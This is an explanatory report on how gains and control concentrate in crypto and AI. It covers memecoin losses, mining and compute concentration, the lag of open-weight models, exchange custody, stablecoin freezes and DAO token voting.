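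The small holders who bought around the FTX collapse also look less unlucky in hindsight, because bitcoin was near its lowest price in years. If the sellers were large investors, they gave up a big gain.

All of this assumes that people held on, and the app data don't show who did. Anyone who sold in late 2022, out of need or panic, made the loss permanent. People with little savings are more likely to have to sell at a bad time, so two buyers who paid the same price can end up with very different results. Some investors also seem to have left during the latest fall. Bitcoin dropped by 23% in November 2026, and US exchange-traded funds that hold it had their largest monthly net outflow since launch, according to ABC News.

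The BIS studies therefore show that most newcomers bought after large price rises and that most were probably losing money by late 2022. This is a narrower claim than "most people lose money on bitcoin". Auer and colleagues thought the finding was reason to look harder at claims that crypto would "democratise" finance. Those claims had some truth as far as access went, because hundreds of millions of people could buy, but the gains depended heavily on when people bought and whether they could afford to wait.

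### The $TRUMP token

Holders of $TRUMP have had no such recovery. It is a memecoin, a token based on a joke, a slogan or a famous name, with no product behind it. Donald Trump launched it on 17 January 2025, three days before his second inauguration. Two Trump-affiliated companies hold 80% of the one billion tokens and are releasing them over three years, according to The Next Web's *Nearly a million investors lost $3.8 billion on the Trump memecoin*. The token's website calls it an expression of support, not an investment opportunity.

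One trader bought nearly 6 million of Trump's memecoin tokens at 18 cents each on the first day and made $109 million by selling them two days later, according to *Thousands of investors in Trump’s memecoin lost $2 billion in just weeks* (Rogelberg, 2025). The price peaked at about $75 on 19 January 2025 and fell to around $16 by early February. In early July 2026 it was $1.78.

Many of the buyers were new to this kind of trading. The analytics firm Chainalysis found that 46.5% of people buying $TRUMP or a similar token from Melania Trump had created their wallets that same day, according to The Block's *Half of TRUMP and MELANIA memecoin holders never bought a 'Solana altcoin'* (2025). Most held small sums, but by 21 January, four days after the launch, around 50 wallets had made more than $10 million each.

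The fullest count comes from another analytics firm, Nansen, and covers the period to the end of June 2026. The Block's *Nearly 1 million wallets are down $3.81 billion on Trump's memecoin* (2026) gives these figures:

| Wallets that bought $TRUMP | Number | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| At a loss | 988,905 | −$3.81 billion |
| In profit | 492,285 | +$4.04 billion |
| All | about 1.48 million | about +$236 million |

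The results include completed sales and paper gains or losses on tokens people still held. Two-thirds of the wallets had lost money, an average of about $3,850 each, though a few very large losses probably raise that average. The profits went mainly to wallets that bought in the first hours, when the token cost less than $1. Nansen described "a small number of early buyers capturing enormous gains" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Close to a million investors of the Trump memecoin lost a collective*). Trump disclosed $636 million in royalties from the token for 2025.

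Chainalysis's figures from May 2025 put the share of wallets that had lost money at about 38%, compared with Nansen's 67%. Of the around 2 million wallets that bought the coin, about 764,000 had lost money, while 58 had made more than $10 million each and about $1.1 billion in total (Newsio's *58 crypto wallets have made millions on Trump’s meme coin* (2025)).

The fall in price over the following year can explain much of the increase in the losing share. But it can't explain why the later count has half a million fewer buyers, because a wallet that has bought a token remains a buyer. Neither firm has published an explanation, but they probably define a purchase differently. Many people buy on an exchange and then move the tokens to their own wallet. The blockchain records the tokens arriving but not what the owner paid, so one firm may count that wallet as a buyer while the other leaves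 it out. Both totals count wallets rather than people, and the firms may also differ in how they treat automated traders, tiny balances, and groups of wallets that seem to have one owner.

### When one trader's profit is another's loss

If a token earns nothing, its holders can only make money from other buyers. Suppose Ann buys a token from its creator for $1 and sells it to Ben for $50. Ben sells it to Carla for $75, and the price then falls to zero. The creator has gained $1, Ann $49 and Ben $25, while Carla has lost $75. The gains and losses add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game.

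If the price had stopped falling at $40, Carla would have lost only $35 and the group as a whole would be $40 ahead. That $40 is the token's price, which Carla can collect only if somebody else pays it. While a price is rising, everyone who still holds the token has a profit on paper, and the losses appear only when buyers run out.

By this arithmetic, Nansen's figures for $TRUMP can't be complete. The wallets it tracked had gained $236 million overall, and Trump had received $636 million, for a total of $872 million. But all the tokens in circulation were worth only about $425 million in early July 2026. If Trump's royalties came from sales and trading of the token, other people must have lost roughly $450 million or more that Nansen didn't count. They were probably customers who bought and sold within exchanges, where trades don't appear on the blockchain. The Block gives a similar warning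 about Nansen's figures for WLFI, another Trump family token, because most trading on exchanges can't be traced publicly.

Bindseil and Schaaf (2025) apply the zero-sum argument to bitcoin in *The distributional consequences of Bitcoin*. Both work at the European Central Bank but wrote in a personal capacity. They point out that buildings earn rent, bonds pay interest and shares pay dividends, but bitcoin produces no income. They also argue that early holders gain at other people's expense even if the price never crashes. Suppose bitcoin keeps rising and early holders sell some to buy houses and cars. The economy produces no more houses and cars than before, so everyone else must get fewer, including people who never owned bitcoin.

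That argument assumes that the early holders' extra spending doesn't put idle workers or factories to use. It would apply just as well to other assets whose prices rise without adding to production, such as land. Bitcoin may also be useful to some people, for example those who can't rely on a bank. In a paper that Bindseil and Schaaf discuss, Biais and colleagues treat such benefits as the source of bitcoin's value, but found that they explained only about 5% of the variation in its returns. Bindseil and Schaaf also say that people have never used bitcoin much for legal purchases. Trading in bitcoin is slightly worse than zero-sum for investors as a group, because they pay exchange fees and the costs of mining.

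A share in a profitable company is different because customers bring in money from outside the group of shareholders. If Carla had paid $75 for a share that paid her $5 a year, she would have her money back after 15 years even if she could never sell the share. Ann and Ben could keep their profits without Carla losing anything.

### Where this could happen in AI

Late buyers of AI shares can still lose money to earlier ones if the company earns less than investors expected. Bindseil and Schaaf list OpenAI and Nvidia among the companies whose early valuations far exceeded what their income could justify, because investors expected rapid growth. If Anthropic's shares fell to $40, people who bought at the offer price of $83 would lose 52%, and anyone who paid the first-day high of $115.10 would lose 65%. Amazon's cheapest shares would still be worth 19 times what Amazon paid for them. The same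 could happen when OpenAI lists its shares, especially if the public buys after a steep rise, as the app users did.

This is a weaker version of the crypto problem, though, since Anthropic can spend its IPO money on building something that customers will pay for. Buyers can also compare the share price with the company's published revenue and costs, which they can't do with $TRUMP because it has no earnings. A buyer who pays far too much for the shares can still lose money.

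A token with an AI-themed name but no claim on any company's revenue would work much like $TRUMP. Some tokens may fall in between, such as those that holders can exchange for computing power. Buyers can ask whether a token would still be worth anything to them if nobody else wanted to buy it. AI shares and crypto can also fall together, so owning both may offer less protection than it seems. The Korea Times attributed part of bitcoin's fall in December 2026 to trouble in AI stocks, which had led investors to sell other risky assets.

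People who only use AI are not in this position. A monthly chatbot subscription isn't an asset that can fall in price, and new customers' money doesn't go to earlier customers. Whether the service is worth the money depends on what they can do with it, and signing up late doesn't make it worth less.

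## Why mining and model training favour large operators

Anyone can still mine bitcoin on a home computer, but the electricity will almost certainly cost more than the computer earns. Nakamoto's rule gave each processor one vote, and over time most of the votes went to large businesses. These businesses only needed lower costs than other miners, and didn't have to break the rules or own any bitcoin early on.

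### From home computers to mining pools

The first miners used the main processors of ordinary computers. They soon found that graphics cards, which do many simple calculations at once, could make far more guesses per second. Some then moved to FPGAs, chips that a user can reconfigure for a particular task, and from 2013 to ASICs, chips built only for mining. *Bitcoin Mining Decentralization via Cost Analysis* (2016) describes FPGAs and ASICs as expensive hardware that most participants would not own for any other purpose. The number of miners had already peaked, according to the paper's count.

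When miners use faster machines, Bitcoin's software makes the puzzle harder so that blocks stay about ten minutes apart, and the total amount of bitcoin produced doesn't rise. A miner who buys a better machine therefore gets a larger share of the same reward, and miners who keep their old machines get less.

*Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly* (Arnosti and Weinberg, 2018) reports that a leading mining machine cost around $2,000 in 2018, and that the electricity to run it for a year in an average US home cost roughly the same. Large miners paid less for both by getting bulk discounts on machines and setting up where power was cheap.

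Mining alone also gives small miners an unpredictable income. A miner with a millionth of the network's computing power finds a block once every 19 years on average. Most miners therefore join pools, whose members combine their computing power and share the rewards in small, regular payments. In 2018 four pools produced more than half of all blocks, and six produced more than three-quarters.

A pool's operator doesn't own the members' machines, and members who dislike what the operator does can take their machines elsewhere. Pool figures can therefore make mining look more concentrated than it is. But if a few big miners supply most of a pool's computing power, pool figures are a poor guide to how many people make the decisions.

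### A contest for a fixed prize

Arnosti and Weinberg explain the concentration with a simple model. Miners compete for a prize worth 1. Miner *i* buys an amount *q*ᵢ of computing power at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit and receives a share of the prize equal to its share of the total computing power, *Q*. Its profit is

*q*ᵢ/*Q* − *c*ᵢ*q*ᵢ.

An extra machine brings in more for a small miner than for a large one, because it takes some of its reward from the machines its owner already has. For a miner with share *x*ᵢ, one more unit of computing power adds (1 − *x*ᵢ)/*Q* to revenue. The miner keeps buying until this equals *c*ᵢ, which gives *x*ᵢ = 1 − *c*ᵢ*Q*. The shares of the *n* active miners must add up to 1, so *Q* = (*n* − 1)/*C*, where *C* is the sum of their unit costs. Each active miner's share is therefore

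*x*ᵢ = 1 − *c*ᵢ(*n* − 1)/*C*.

If all miners have the same costs, each gets 1/*n* of the prize. Bitcoin's supporters hoped for this outcome, but it is fragile. With two miners whose costs are 1 and 2, *C* is 3, so the lower-cost miner gets two-thirds of the prize and the other gets one-third. If a second miner with a cost of 1 joins, *C* becomes 4 and the higher-cost miner's share falls to 1 − 2 × 2/4 = 0, which drives that miner out.

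Smaller differences in cost also have large effects:

| Miners and their unit costs | Share of each cheaper miner | Share of each costlier miner |
|---|---|---|
| One at 1, one at 2 | 67% | 33% |
| Two at 1, one at 2 | 50% | 0 |
| One at 0.8, ten at 1 | 26% | 7.4% |
| One at 0.8, a hundred at 1 | 21% | 0.8% |

A miner whose costs are 20% lower than an active rival's has at least 20% of all the computing power, however many others take part. Five miners with that advantage would push out all the miners with higher costs.

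These examples assume that a miner's unit cost stays the same as the miner grows, but large operators can cool and power each machine more cheaply. They also lose fewer blocks when two miners solve the puzzle at nearly the same time, because a miner hears about its own block first and builds on it. To capture these economies of scale, Arnosti and Weinberg divide the prize in proportion to *q*ᵢ raised to a power α above 1. With α at 1.1, a miner that doubles its spending multiplies its claim on the prize by 2.14.

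An active miner then needs a share of at least 1 − 1/α to avoid a loss, so the market can support at most α/(α − 1) miners. Even if all miners pay the same prices, that limit is 21 when α is 1.05 and 11 when α is 1.1.

Economies of scale can also protect established miners from new competitors. With α at 1.1, eleven of them can keep out a newcomer whose costs are 8% lower. It would have to be large to be efficient, and adding that much computing power would cut the reward per machine for every miner, including the newcomer.

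The model probably exaggerates how far one miner can grow. Cheap electricity is limited in any one place, so a miner's costs may rise as it expands. The model also takes the value of the prize as given, but if one miner came close to a majority, buyers might lose confidence in bitcoin and its price might fall.

### How concentrated mining became

Makarov and Schoar traced payments from the 20 largest mining pools to the individual miners who worked for them. They found that the top 10% of miners had 90% of the capacity, and the top 0.1%, about 50 miners, had close to half. Mining had been highly concentrated for the five years before their 2021 study.

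Makarov and Schoar estimated that 60% to 80% of mining capacity was in China between 2015 and April 2020. They based this on the exchanges where miners sold their rewards, assuming that people tend to use a local one. They checked the method against an event in April 2021, when the authorities cut off power in Xinjiang, a Chinese province with cheap coal-fired electricity. The miners who went offline had been selling through the exchanges that the method linked to China. The concentration of mining in China fits the contest model, in which miners with cheap electricity take most of the prize.

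They also found that mining became less concentrated after sharp rises in bitcoin's price and more concentrated when the price dropped or when the software halved the number of new coins per block, as it does roughly every four years. The model doesn't explain this, because in it a larger prize makes everyone buy more computing power but leaves their shares unchanged. The difference is probably that real miners already own machines of different ages. When the price falls, miners with old machines or expensive power switch off their machines first. If the same pattern held during bitcoin's fall in 2026, a small group would have gained more control as the coins lost value.

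Ju and colleagues give a more favourable picture of crypto as a whole. By their entropy measure, block production became more widely spread over time on most of the seven blockchains they tracked, including Ethereum and Solana. On two others, BNB and Ronin, it spread in sudden steps because the networks' operators admitted more block producers, and outsiders still needed permission to join.

Bitcoin's block production, however, has become more concentrated since late 2021. The trend in software development also reversed, from mid-2020 for Bitcoin and from 2022 for the other blockchains. Trading on exchanges showed no lasting trend. Its entropy stayed between 2.24 and 3.48 bits, equivalent to 5 to 11 equally large exchanges, even though new exchanges kept opening.

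Ju and colleagues usually count each pool as one participant, while Makarov and Schoar count the miners inside it, so their results don't contradict each other. If a pool split in two, Ju and colleagues' measure of decentralisation would rise even though the machines still had the same owners. As with wallets, one person may also run several block producers, so true decentralisation could be lower than Ju and colleagues' figures suggest.

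Their results count against the idea that crypto always becomes more concentrated with age. The site OpenSea, for example, had nearly all the trade in digital collectibles until 2022, when a rival called Blur took a large share. Economies of scale make concentration likely, but a new competitor or a change in the rules can reverse it.

### Voting with tokens instead of machines

Ethereum made such a change in 2022, when it replaced mining with proof of stake, the system based on committed tokens. Block producers under proof of stake, called validators, can lose their tokens if they cheat. In many proof-of-stake systems, a validator's voting weight equals the number of tokens it has committed. Arnosti and Weinberg thought switching to proof of stake might help, because the cost of buying tokens varies much less between people than the cost of electricity does.

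Votes are still unequal when cheap electricity no longer gives an advantage. Someone with 30% of the committed tokens has 30% of the votes and can expect about 30% of the rewards, which keeps their share from shrinking. People who bought early or received tokens as insiders can therefore turn ownership directly into control.

In *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (2025), Motepalli and Jacobsen studied ten proof-of-stake blockchains and found that a few validators held much of the stake. In the kind of system they studied, validators with two-thirds of the stake must approve each block, so a group with just over a third can stop the network. Motepalli and Jacobsen suggest basing votes on the square root of a validator's stake, which would give someone with 100 tokens 10 votes instead of 100. But that person could register as 100 validators with one token each and get 100 votes,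 unless the system could tell that they were the same person. Arnosti and Weinberg saw the same problem with any attempt to give large miners less than a proportional reward.

### Why large AI developers have lower average costs

Large AI developers have an advantage because of the cost of training, not because developers compete for a fixed prize. If a company builds a more useful model, people may spend more on AI in total, so its gain need not be its rivals' loss.

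Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide a developer's costs into three parts: a large fixed cost to train a general model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each kind of work, and a low cost each time somebody uses it. If training costs *F*, each unit of use costs *c* to provide, and customers buy *q* units, the average cost per unit is

*F*/*q* + *c*.

If *F* is $1 billion and *c* is $1, a developer that sells 100 million units has an average cost of $11, of which $10 is for training. For a developer that sells a billion units, the average is $2. At a price of $3, the larger developer makes a profit and the smaller one loses $8 per unit.

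Half of the $2 pays for training and half for serving customers. This is close to OpenAI's position in 2025, when it split its computing power about evenly between research and training on one side and serving users on the other, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). By that point, a company has already gained much of the benefit of growth. In the example, a tenfold increase from a billion units to 10 billion would save only another 90 cents per unit.

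A smaller developer can also spend less on training. If it can build a good enough model for $100 million, its average cost at 100 million units is $2, the same as the larger company's. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K2.5 model in January 2026, five months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-5. On the group's general index of capability, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150. The GPT-5 training estimate is speculative, and neither training estimate includes the cost of failed experiments, but the comparison suggests that developing a model with similar capability a few months later is much cheaper than developing the first one.

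### Whether the market will tip

The cost of training a leading model also affects how many developers can survive. Suppose customers will buy a billion units at $5 each. After $1 in running costs, each unit leaves $4 towards training. A developer that spends $1 billion on training must sell 250 million units to break even, so the market can support four developers. If training costs triple to $3 billion, each developer must sell 750 million units, and the market can support only one. If the market also triples, to 3 billion units, it can support four again.

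Korinek and Vipra considered it unclear whether spending on computing power for leading AI systems or demand for AI would grow faster. Spending had roughly tripled every year for 15 years, and demand was growing as well. Spending was still rising in 2026, when OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to computing power, around three times its 2025 budget.

They also point to economies of scope, the savings from using one product for many purposes. The same model can edit a report, plan a holiday and find a mistake in a program, so its owner can spread the training cost over many markets. A company that trained a model for only one of those uses would have to recover the whole cost from that use.

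They worry that the market could "tip", as several internet markets did in the 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, until most gave up and one or two survivors could raise prices. Some of the causes of tipping are weaker in AI. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little directly when somebody else signs up. Conversations with users can provide training data, but they are not the main source of better models. Habit may matter more, since people who are used to one service often don't try another.

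AI also has a feedback loop that social networks lacked. Developers use their own models to write code and do research, so the company with the best model may improve its next one faster than its rivals can. A small lead would keep growing if this effect is strong enough to outweigh any increase in the difficulty of further progress.

In September 2023 an early draft of the paper described a market with one clear leader, OpenAI's GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that scored above the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. OpenAI's early lead was therefore not enough to hold the market, although xAI's example is encouraging mainly for people who can raise billions of dollars. Low prices also don't show that the market will stay competitive, since prices were low in the internet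 markets too before one or a few firms came to dominate them.

### Suppliers that are also competitors

A developer may also depend on its rivals for inputs such as computing power. Google designs its own AI chips, rents out computing power, trains models and builds them into its search engine and email. Economists call this vertical integration. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that it can lower prices, because a company that makes its own chips doesn't pay another firm's profit margin on them. But an integrated company could also refuse to supply a competitor, or supply it on worse terms.

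They gave the example of Microsoft, which was then the only company renting computing power to OpenAI and was also developing competing models. OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft and also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has started renting computing power to both Anthropic and Google. So far, suppliers have often preferred to earn money by renting to rivals, but that may change if computing power becomes so scarce that they would rather keep it for their own models.

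*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found both concentration and competition. The five largest US technology firms invested $400 billion in capital in 2025, with $660 billion forecast for 2026. Three companies had 74% of the world market for cloud computing (computing power rented over the internet) in 2023. Nvidia had 90% of the market for GPUs, the type of chip most developers use to train models.

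But the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number with a model on what the OECD calls the economic frontier rose from 2 to 8 over three years, and models usually stayed there for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices also fell steeply.

The economic frontier includes any model that is the cheapest at its level of quality. A small, cheap model can qualify, so having eight companies on the frontier doesn't mean that all eight could build the most capable model. Similarly, the count of 47 developers gives a company with a few customers the same weight as OpenAI. These figures are good evidence that users have a choice of models, but weaker evidence that many companies could afford to compete to build the most capable ones.

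The OECD considers the risks to competition real and expects them to grow, partly because a few companies own the chips and data centres that the others need. It also cautions that a concentrated market can still be competitive. Eight developers can compete hard on price while most of them pay the same few suppliers. Users then benefit, and the suppliers earn money whichever developer wins.

### Who owns the computing power

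Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, largely because of its own chips. Chinese companies had just over 5%, less than any of the leading US owners. Epoch AI bases these estimates on company accounts and analysts' reports, and excludes chips smuggled into China.

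By this measure AI is more concentrated than bitcoin mining was in Makarov and Schoar's data, where the 50 or so largest miners had half of the capacity. But unlike a majority of mining capacity, a majority of AI computing power doesn't give its owners control over the rest. They can still decide who rents their machines and at what price.

Many of the machines run other companies' models. Epoch AI estimated how much computing power each of five leading developers used in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips:

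| Developer | H100 equivalents used | 90% range | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

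OpenAI's total was about 17 times what it had been two years earlier, but Epoch AI estimated that it was 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power, and the five developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs other products, such as the systems that choose adverts and posts on Facebook, or is rented to smaller customers.

A new developer can therefore rent machines without building a data centre, much as a small miner could join a pool. But a miner who leaves a pool keeps the machines, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs and would lose access to them if they left their providers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that both companies have reportedly wanted to invest in their own computing power.

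### How far behind the downloadable models are

People who use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, don't have to pay for training. In the earlier formula, the *F*/*q* term is zero for them, and they pay only the running cost, *c*. How much this weakens the large developers depends on how good the open-weight models are.

Open-weight models are usually a few months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

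Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models can complete and estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up, but Epoch AI's figures don't yet show the gap closing.

The lag is longer in some fields. In cybersecurity it was six to seven months in October 2026, as Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A British government institute had estimated four to seven months that summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). All of these comparisons cover only closed models that outsiders can test, so they would miss a better model that a developer kept private.

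A lag of a few months would be ruinous for miners, whose machines earn less as soon as other people have faster ones. An AI model can still do everything it did on the day of its release, so a teacher who uses one to prepare lessons loses nothing when a better model comes out. But some uses are more like mining, because people use AI against each other. A company defending its network with a six-month-old model may be in trouble if an attacker has the newest one, and so may a trader whose competitors can analyse the news faster.

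In *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, compares today's AI with the computers of the 1960s. Those computers were huge and expensive, made by companies such as IBM, and many people on the left saw them as tools of the military and big business. A group of hobbyists in California wanted computers to spread power instead, which required making them small and cheap. Their work led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

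Barak fears that AI is moving in the opposite direction. Developers have found that models improve predictably with more computing power and data, so they build ever larger data centres. The few who can afford these might keep all the economic value. He doesn't think this is inevitable, because people and legislators can choose to give up some efficiency for individual freedom.

The comparison with personal computers is more encouraging for a fixed level of ability than for the best available. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from no more than a year earlier. The Apple II was also less powerful than the mainframes of its day, but it was useful, and its owner could run it without IBM's permission.

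Apple, however, made money on every computer it sold, while developers of open-weight models give away the part that was expensive to produce, so they need another reason to pay for it. Korinek and Vipra suggest that Meta could afford to release its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising and, as a latecomer, had little chance of selling them. Meta or Moonshot would have more to lose by giving away a model that led the market. If either kept such a model closed, most users of its earlier models could not afford to train a successor.

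## Who controls access and decisions

Nobody needs permission to use Bitcoin or Ethereum. Anyone can download the software, keep a full copy of the ledger and check every payment on it, but very few people do. Most rely on companies to do it for them, and those companies can turn customers away, lose their money or decide what they see. Many crypto projects also set their rules by vote, which can concentrate control because people with more tokens have more votes.

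### Why most people go through a company

Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the messaging app Signal, built two applications on Ethereum to see how such apps worked. *My first impressions of web3* (Marlinspike, 2022) starts from the premise that people don't want to run their own servers and never will. A phone or web browser can't realistically hold a blockchain, so an app has to query a server that does. Almost all Ethereum apps used servers run by one of two companies, Infura and Alchemy. The companies didn't sign their responses and the apps didn't check them, so users trusted whatever came back.

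He also made a non-fungible token (NFT), a blockchain record that names the owner of a particular item, usually a picture. After a few days the marketplace OpenSea removed it without explanation. It then disappeared from his wallet app, because the app got its list of NFTs from OpenSea. The blockchain still recorded him as the owner, but nobody using an ordinary wallet could see the NFT.

Fortune (2022) reported that Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, called this a correct criticism of the current system but said it missed where the system was going. Dixon's reply, in *First Impressions of web3* (2022), was that nobody had promised a world without centralised services. He cared about whether the benefits of a growing network went to one company or to everyone who built on it. A rival to OpenSea can read the same ownership records, but a rival to Facebook can't copy Facebook's list of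 who knows whom.

OpenSea later lost trade to its rival Blur, which supports Dixon's argument. But Marlinspike had already compared the situation to email, where he can run his own mail server and Gmail still handles the other end of his messages. Competition can replace one gatekeeper with another and leave most people just as dependent.

Bitcoin's payment records suggest how much people rely on these businesses. Makarov and Schoar estimated that 90% of the volume on the blockchain was not economically meaningful, largely because people move coins through chains of their own addresses to hide where the coins went. Of the remaining volume since 2015, 75% involved exchanges or similar businesses, such as online wallets and trading desks. That figure is a share of the value of payments, not of the number of people. It also leaves out trades between two customers of the same exchange, which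 aren't recorded on the blockchain, so it probably understates how much bitcoin trading depends on exchanges.

Intermediaries have also appeared in block production. An Ethereum validator can assemble its own block or take one from a specialist builder through a go-between called a relay. Brown (2023) noted in *Measuring the Concentration of Control in Contemporary Ethereum* that several prominent builders and relays left out transactions that met certain criteria. Those transactions took about 68% longer to get into a block. The builders delayed these users' transactions but couldn't shut them out, because a validator who ignored the restrictions would eventually include them.

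### What FTX's customers owned

An exchange has much more power over its customers, because it holds their private keys. FTX's terms said that coins in a customer's account remained the customer's property and that the company could not lend them out (Leonhardt, 2022, *FTX users have a leg up on other crypto bankruptcy victims*). But its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, misappropriated billions of dollars of customers' money (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*). When customers rushed to withdraw in November 2022, FTX couldn't pay and suspended transactions.

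A promise that customers own their coins protects them most when the coins are still there and someone can identify whose they are. Leonhardt explained that if FTX had mixed customers' money with other funds, its other creditors could argue that customers had no special right to the money. Customers would then be unsecured creditors, who are among the last to get paid.

In 2024 the bankruptcy judge approved a repayment plan that eventually gave FTX's customers about 119% of what their accounts had been worth in dollars on 11 November 2022, as Banking Dive reported. He had allowed FTX to value claims at prices from that day, when bitcoin cost $16,871, according to Protos' *FTX customers to be repaid at $16,871 bitcoin prices*. The liquidators of FTX's Bahamian business expected to pay eligible claims in full, plus 9% simple interest a year, according to PwC's *FTX Digital*.

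At a 119% payout, a customer who had one bitcoin at FTX would get about $20,080. That would have bought less than half a bitcoin at $42,154, the price when Protos reported the judge's ruling, and about 0.4 of one on 4 December 2026. Someone who had kept their bitcoin in their own wallet would still have all of it, but they would have had to look after the key all that time, and nobody would have repaid them if they had lost it.

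### Tokens that a company can freeze

Keeping your own key gives less protection if the token is a stablecoin, which is designed to hold a steady value, usually $1. The largest stablecoin company, Tether, issues USDT and keeps dollars and other assets to back it. The program that runs USDT includes a list of blocked addresses, which Tether can edit. The program rejects any transfer from those addresses, even when the owner signs with the right key. Tether can also destroy tokens held at blocked addresses.

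Tether (2026) announced in April that it had frozen $344 million at two addresses in coordination with the US government, and that it had frozen more than $4.4 billion to date. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, found that in 2025 Tether blocked 4,163 addresses holding $1.26 billion. Tether also unblocked 383 addresses that year and destroyed $698 million of tokens.

Tether freezes tokens to combat fraud and sanctions evasion, and a quick freeze can stop a thief from moving a victim's savings. Critics have attacked Tether's rival Circle for freezing too slowly, according to DL News' *Tether helps US feds by freezing $344m in USDT tied to crime*. But Tether can also block an honest trader's address after the trader accepts stolen tokens. Only 3.6% of blocked addresses have ever been unblocked, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* by EMM Legal, a law firm that advertises help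 with challenging freezes.

The US GENIUS Act of 2025 (*119th Congress Public Law 27*) requires regulated issuers to be able to seize, freeze or destroy stablecoins under "lawful orders" from a court or an authorised federal agency. The law firm Steptoe reads the Act's requirement to block illegal transactions as covering payments between other people, even when the issuer isn't directly involved. Someone who holds such a token therefore depends on both the issuer and the government, much like someone with a bank account.

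Bitcoin has no issuer who could do this. Makarov and Schoar found that exchanges which check their customers' identities still received money indirectly from exchanges that don't. They argued that stopping these transfers completely would require a monitoring company to approve every payment. That company would be the kind of trusted middleman Nakamoto wanted to remove.

### How token voting works

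Many blockchain projects make decisions through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote with tokens. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The project runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. It issues governance tokens, each normally worth one vote. Somebody proposes a change, such as a lower fee or a grant from the project's funds, and token holders vote on it or delegate their votes.

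If the vote takes place on the blockchain, a smart contract can count the votes and make the change without anyone's help, but each voter has to pay a transaction fee. Many DAOs therefore vote on a website such as Snapshot, which is cheaper. Somebody then has to carry out the result, and could ignore it.

Balietti and colleagues name concentrated tokens and low participation among the main problems of DAOs. Each makes the other worse. Suppose a founder has 20% of the tokens. If only a quarter of the other tokens vote, they also add up to 20%, so the founder can tie with everybody else even if they all vote the other way. With any lower turnout, the founder wins alone. In general, someone with a share *h* of the tokens can beat all other voters if the turnout among the other tokens is below

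*h*/(1 − *h*).

If each token carries one vote, a holder with 5% of the tokens can outvote everyone else when holders of less than 5.3% of the remaining tokens vote. Turnout could plausibly be that low, since a person with $50 of tokens has little reason to spend an evening on a technical proposal and may have to pay a fee to vote.

The analytics firm Chainalysis reported in 2022 that in several large DAOs, fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the votes. In July 2024 a group of traders won a vote at Compound, a lending project, to move about $24 million of its tokens into an investment scheme the group ran. The vote was about 682,000 to 634,000, out of 10 million tokens, so turnout was about 13% and 7% of the tokens were enough to win. The group dropped the plan after other members protested and negotiated with it, which shows that members could also influence decisions outside formal votes.

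The FTX bankruptcy involved an extreme case, MAPS, a token that was supposed to give users of a travel app a role in governing it. FTX and its related companies held more than 99% of the supply, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *In re FTX Trading, Ltd*. Even if every other holder had voted against them, the outcome would have been the same. We can't infer much about ordinary DAOs from this case, but it shows that a token can carry a vote and still give its owner no influence.

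### What the code did not foresee

Supporters of decentralised finance (DeFi), which offers trading and loans through smart contracts, hoped that fixed code would remove the need to trust anyone in charge. In *DeFi risks and the decentralisation illusion*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Aramonte, Huang and Schrimpf (2021) argued that this can't fully work. They drew on an old idea in economics that no contract can cover every situation, and that companies exist partly because somebody needs the authority to deal with whatever the contract left out. Code has the same limitation. A lending program may have no rule for a sudden crash in one token or a new kind of attack, so somebody has to decide what to do.

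At DeFi projects, those people are the holders of governance tokens, who are often the developers. The paper compares them to a company's shareholders. It adds that blockchains tend to concentrate power for other reasons, including the coins that many projects set aside for insiders. It describes the idea that a project can run without anyone in control as an illusion.

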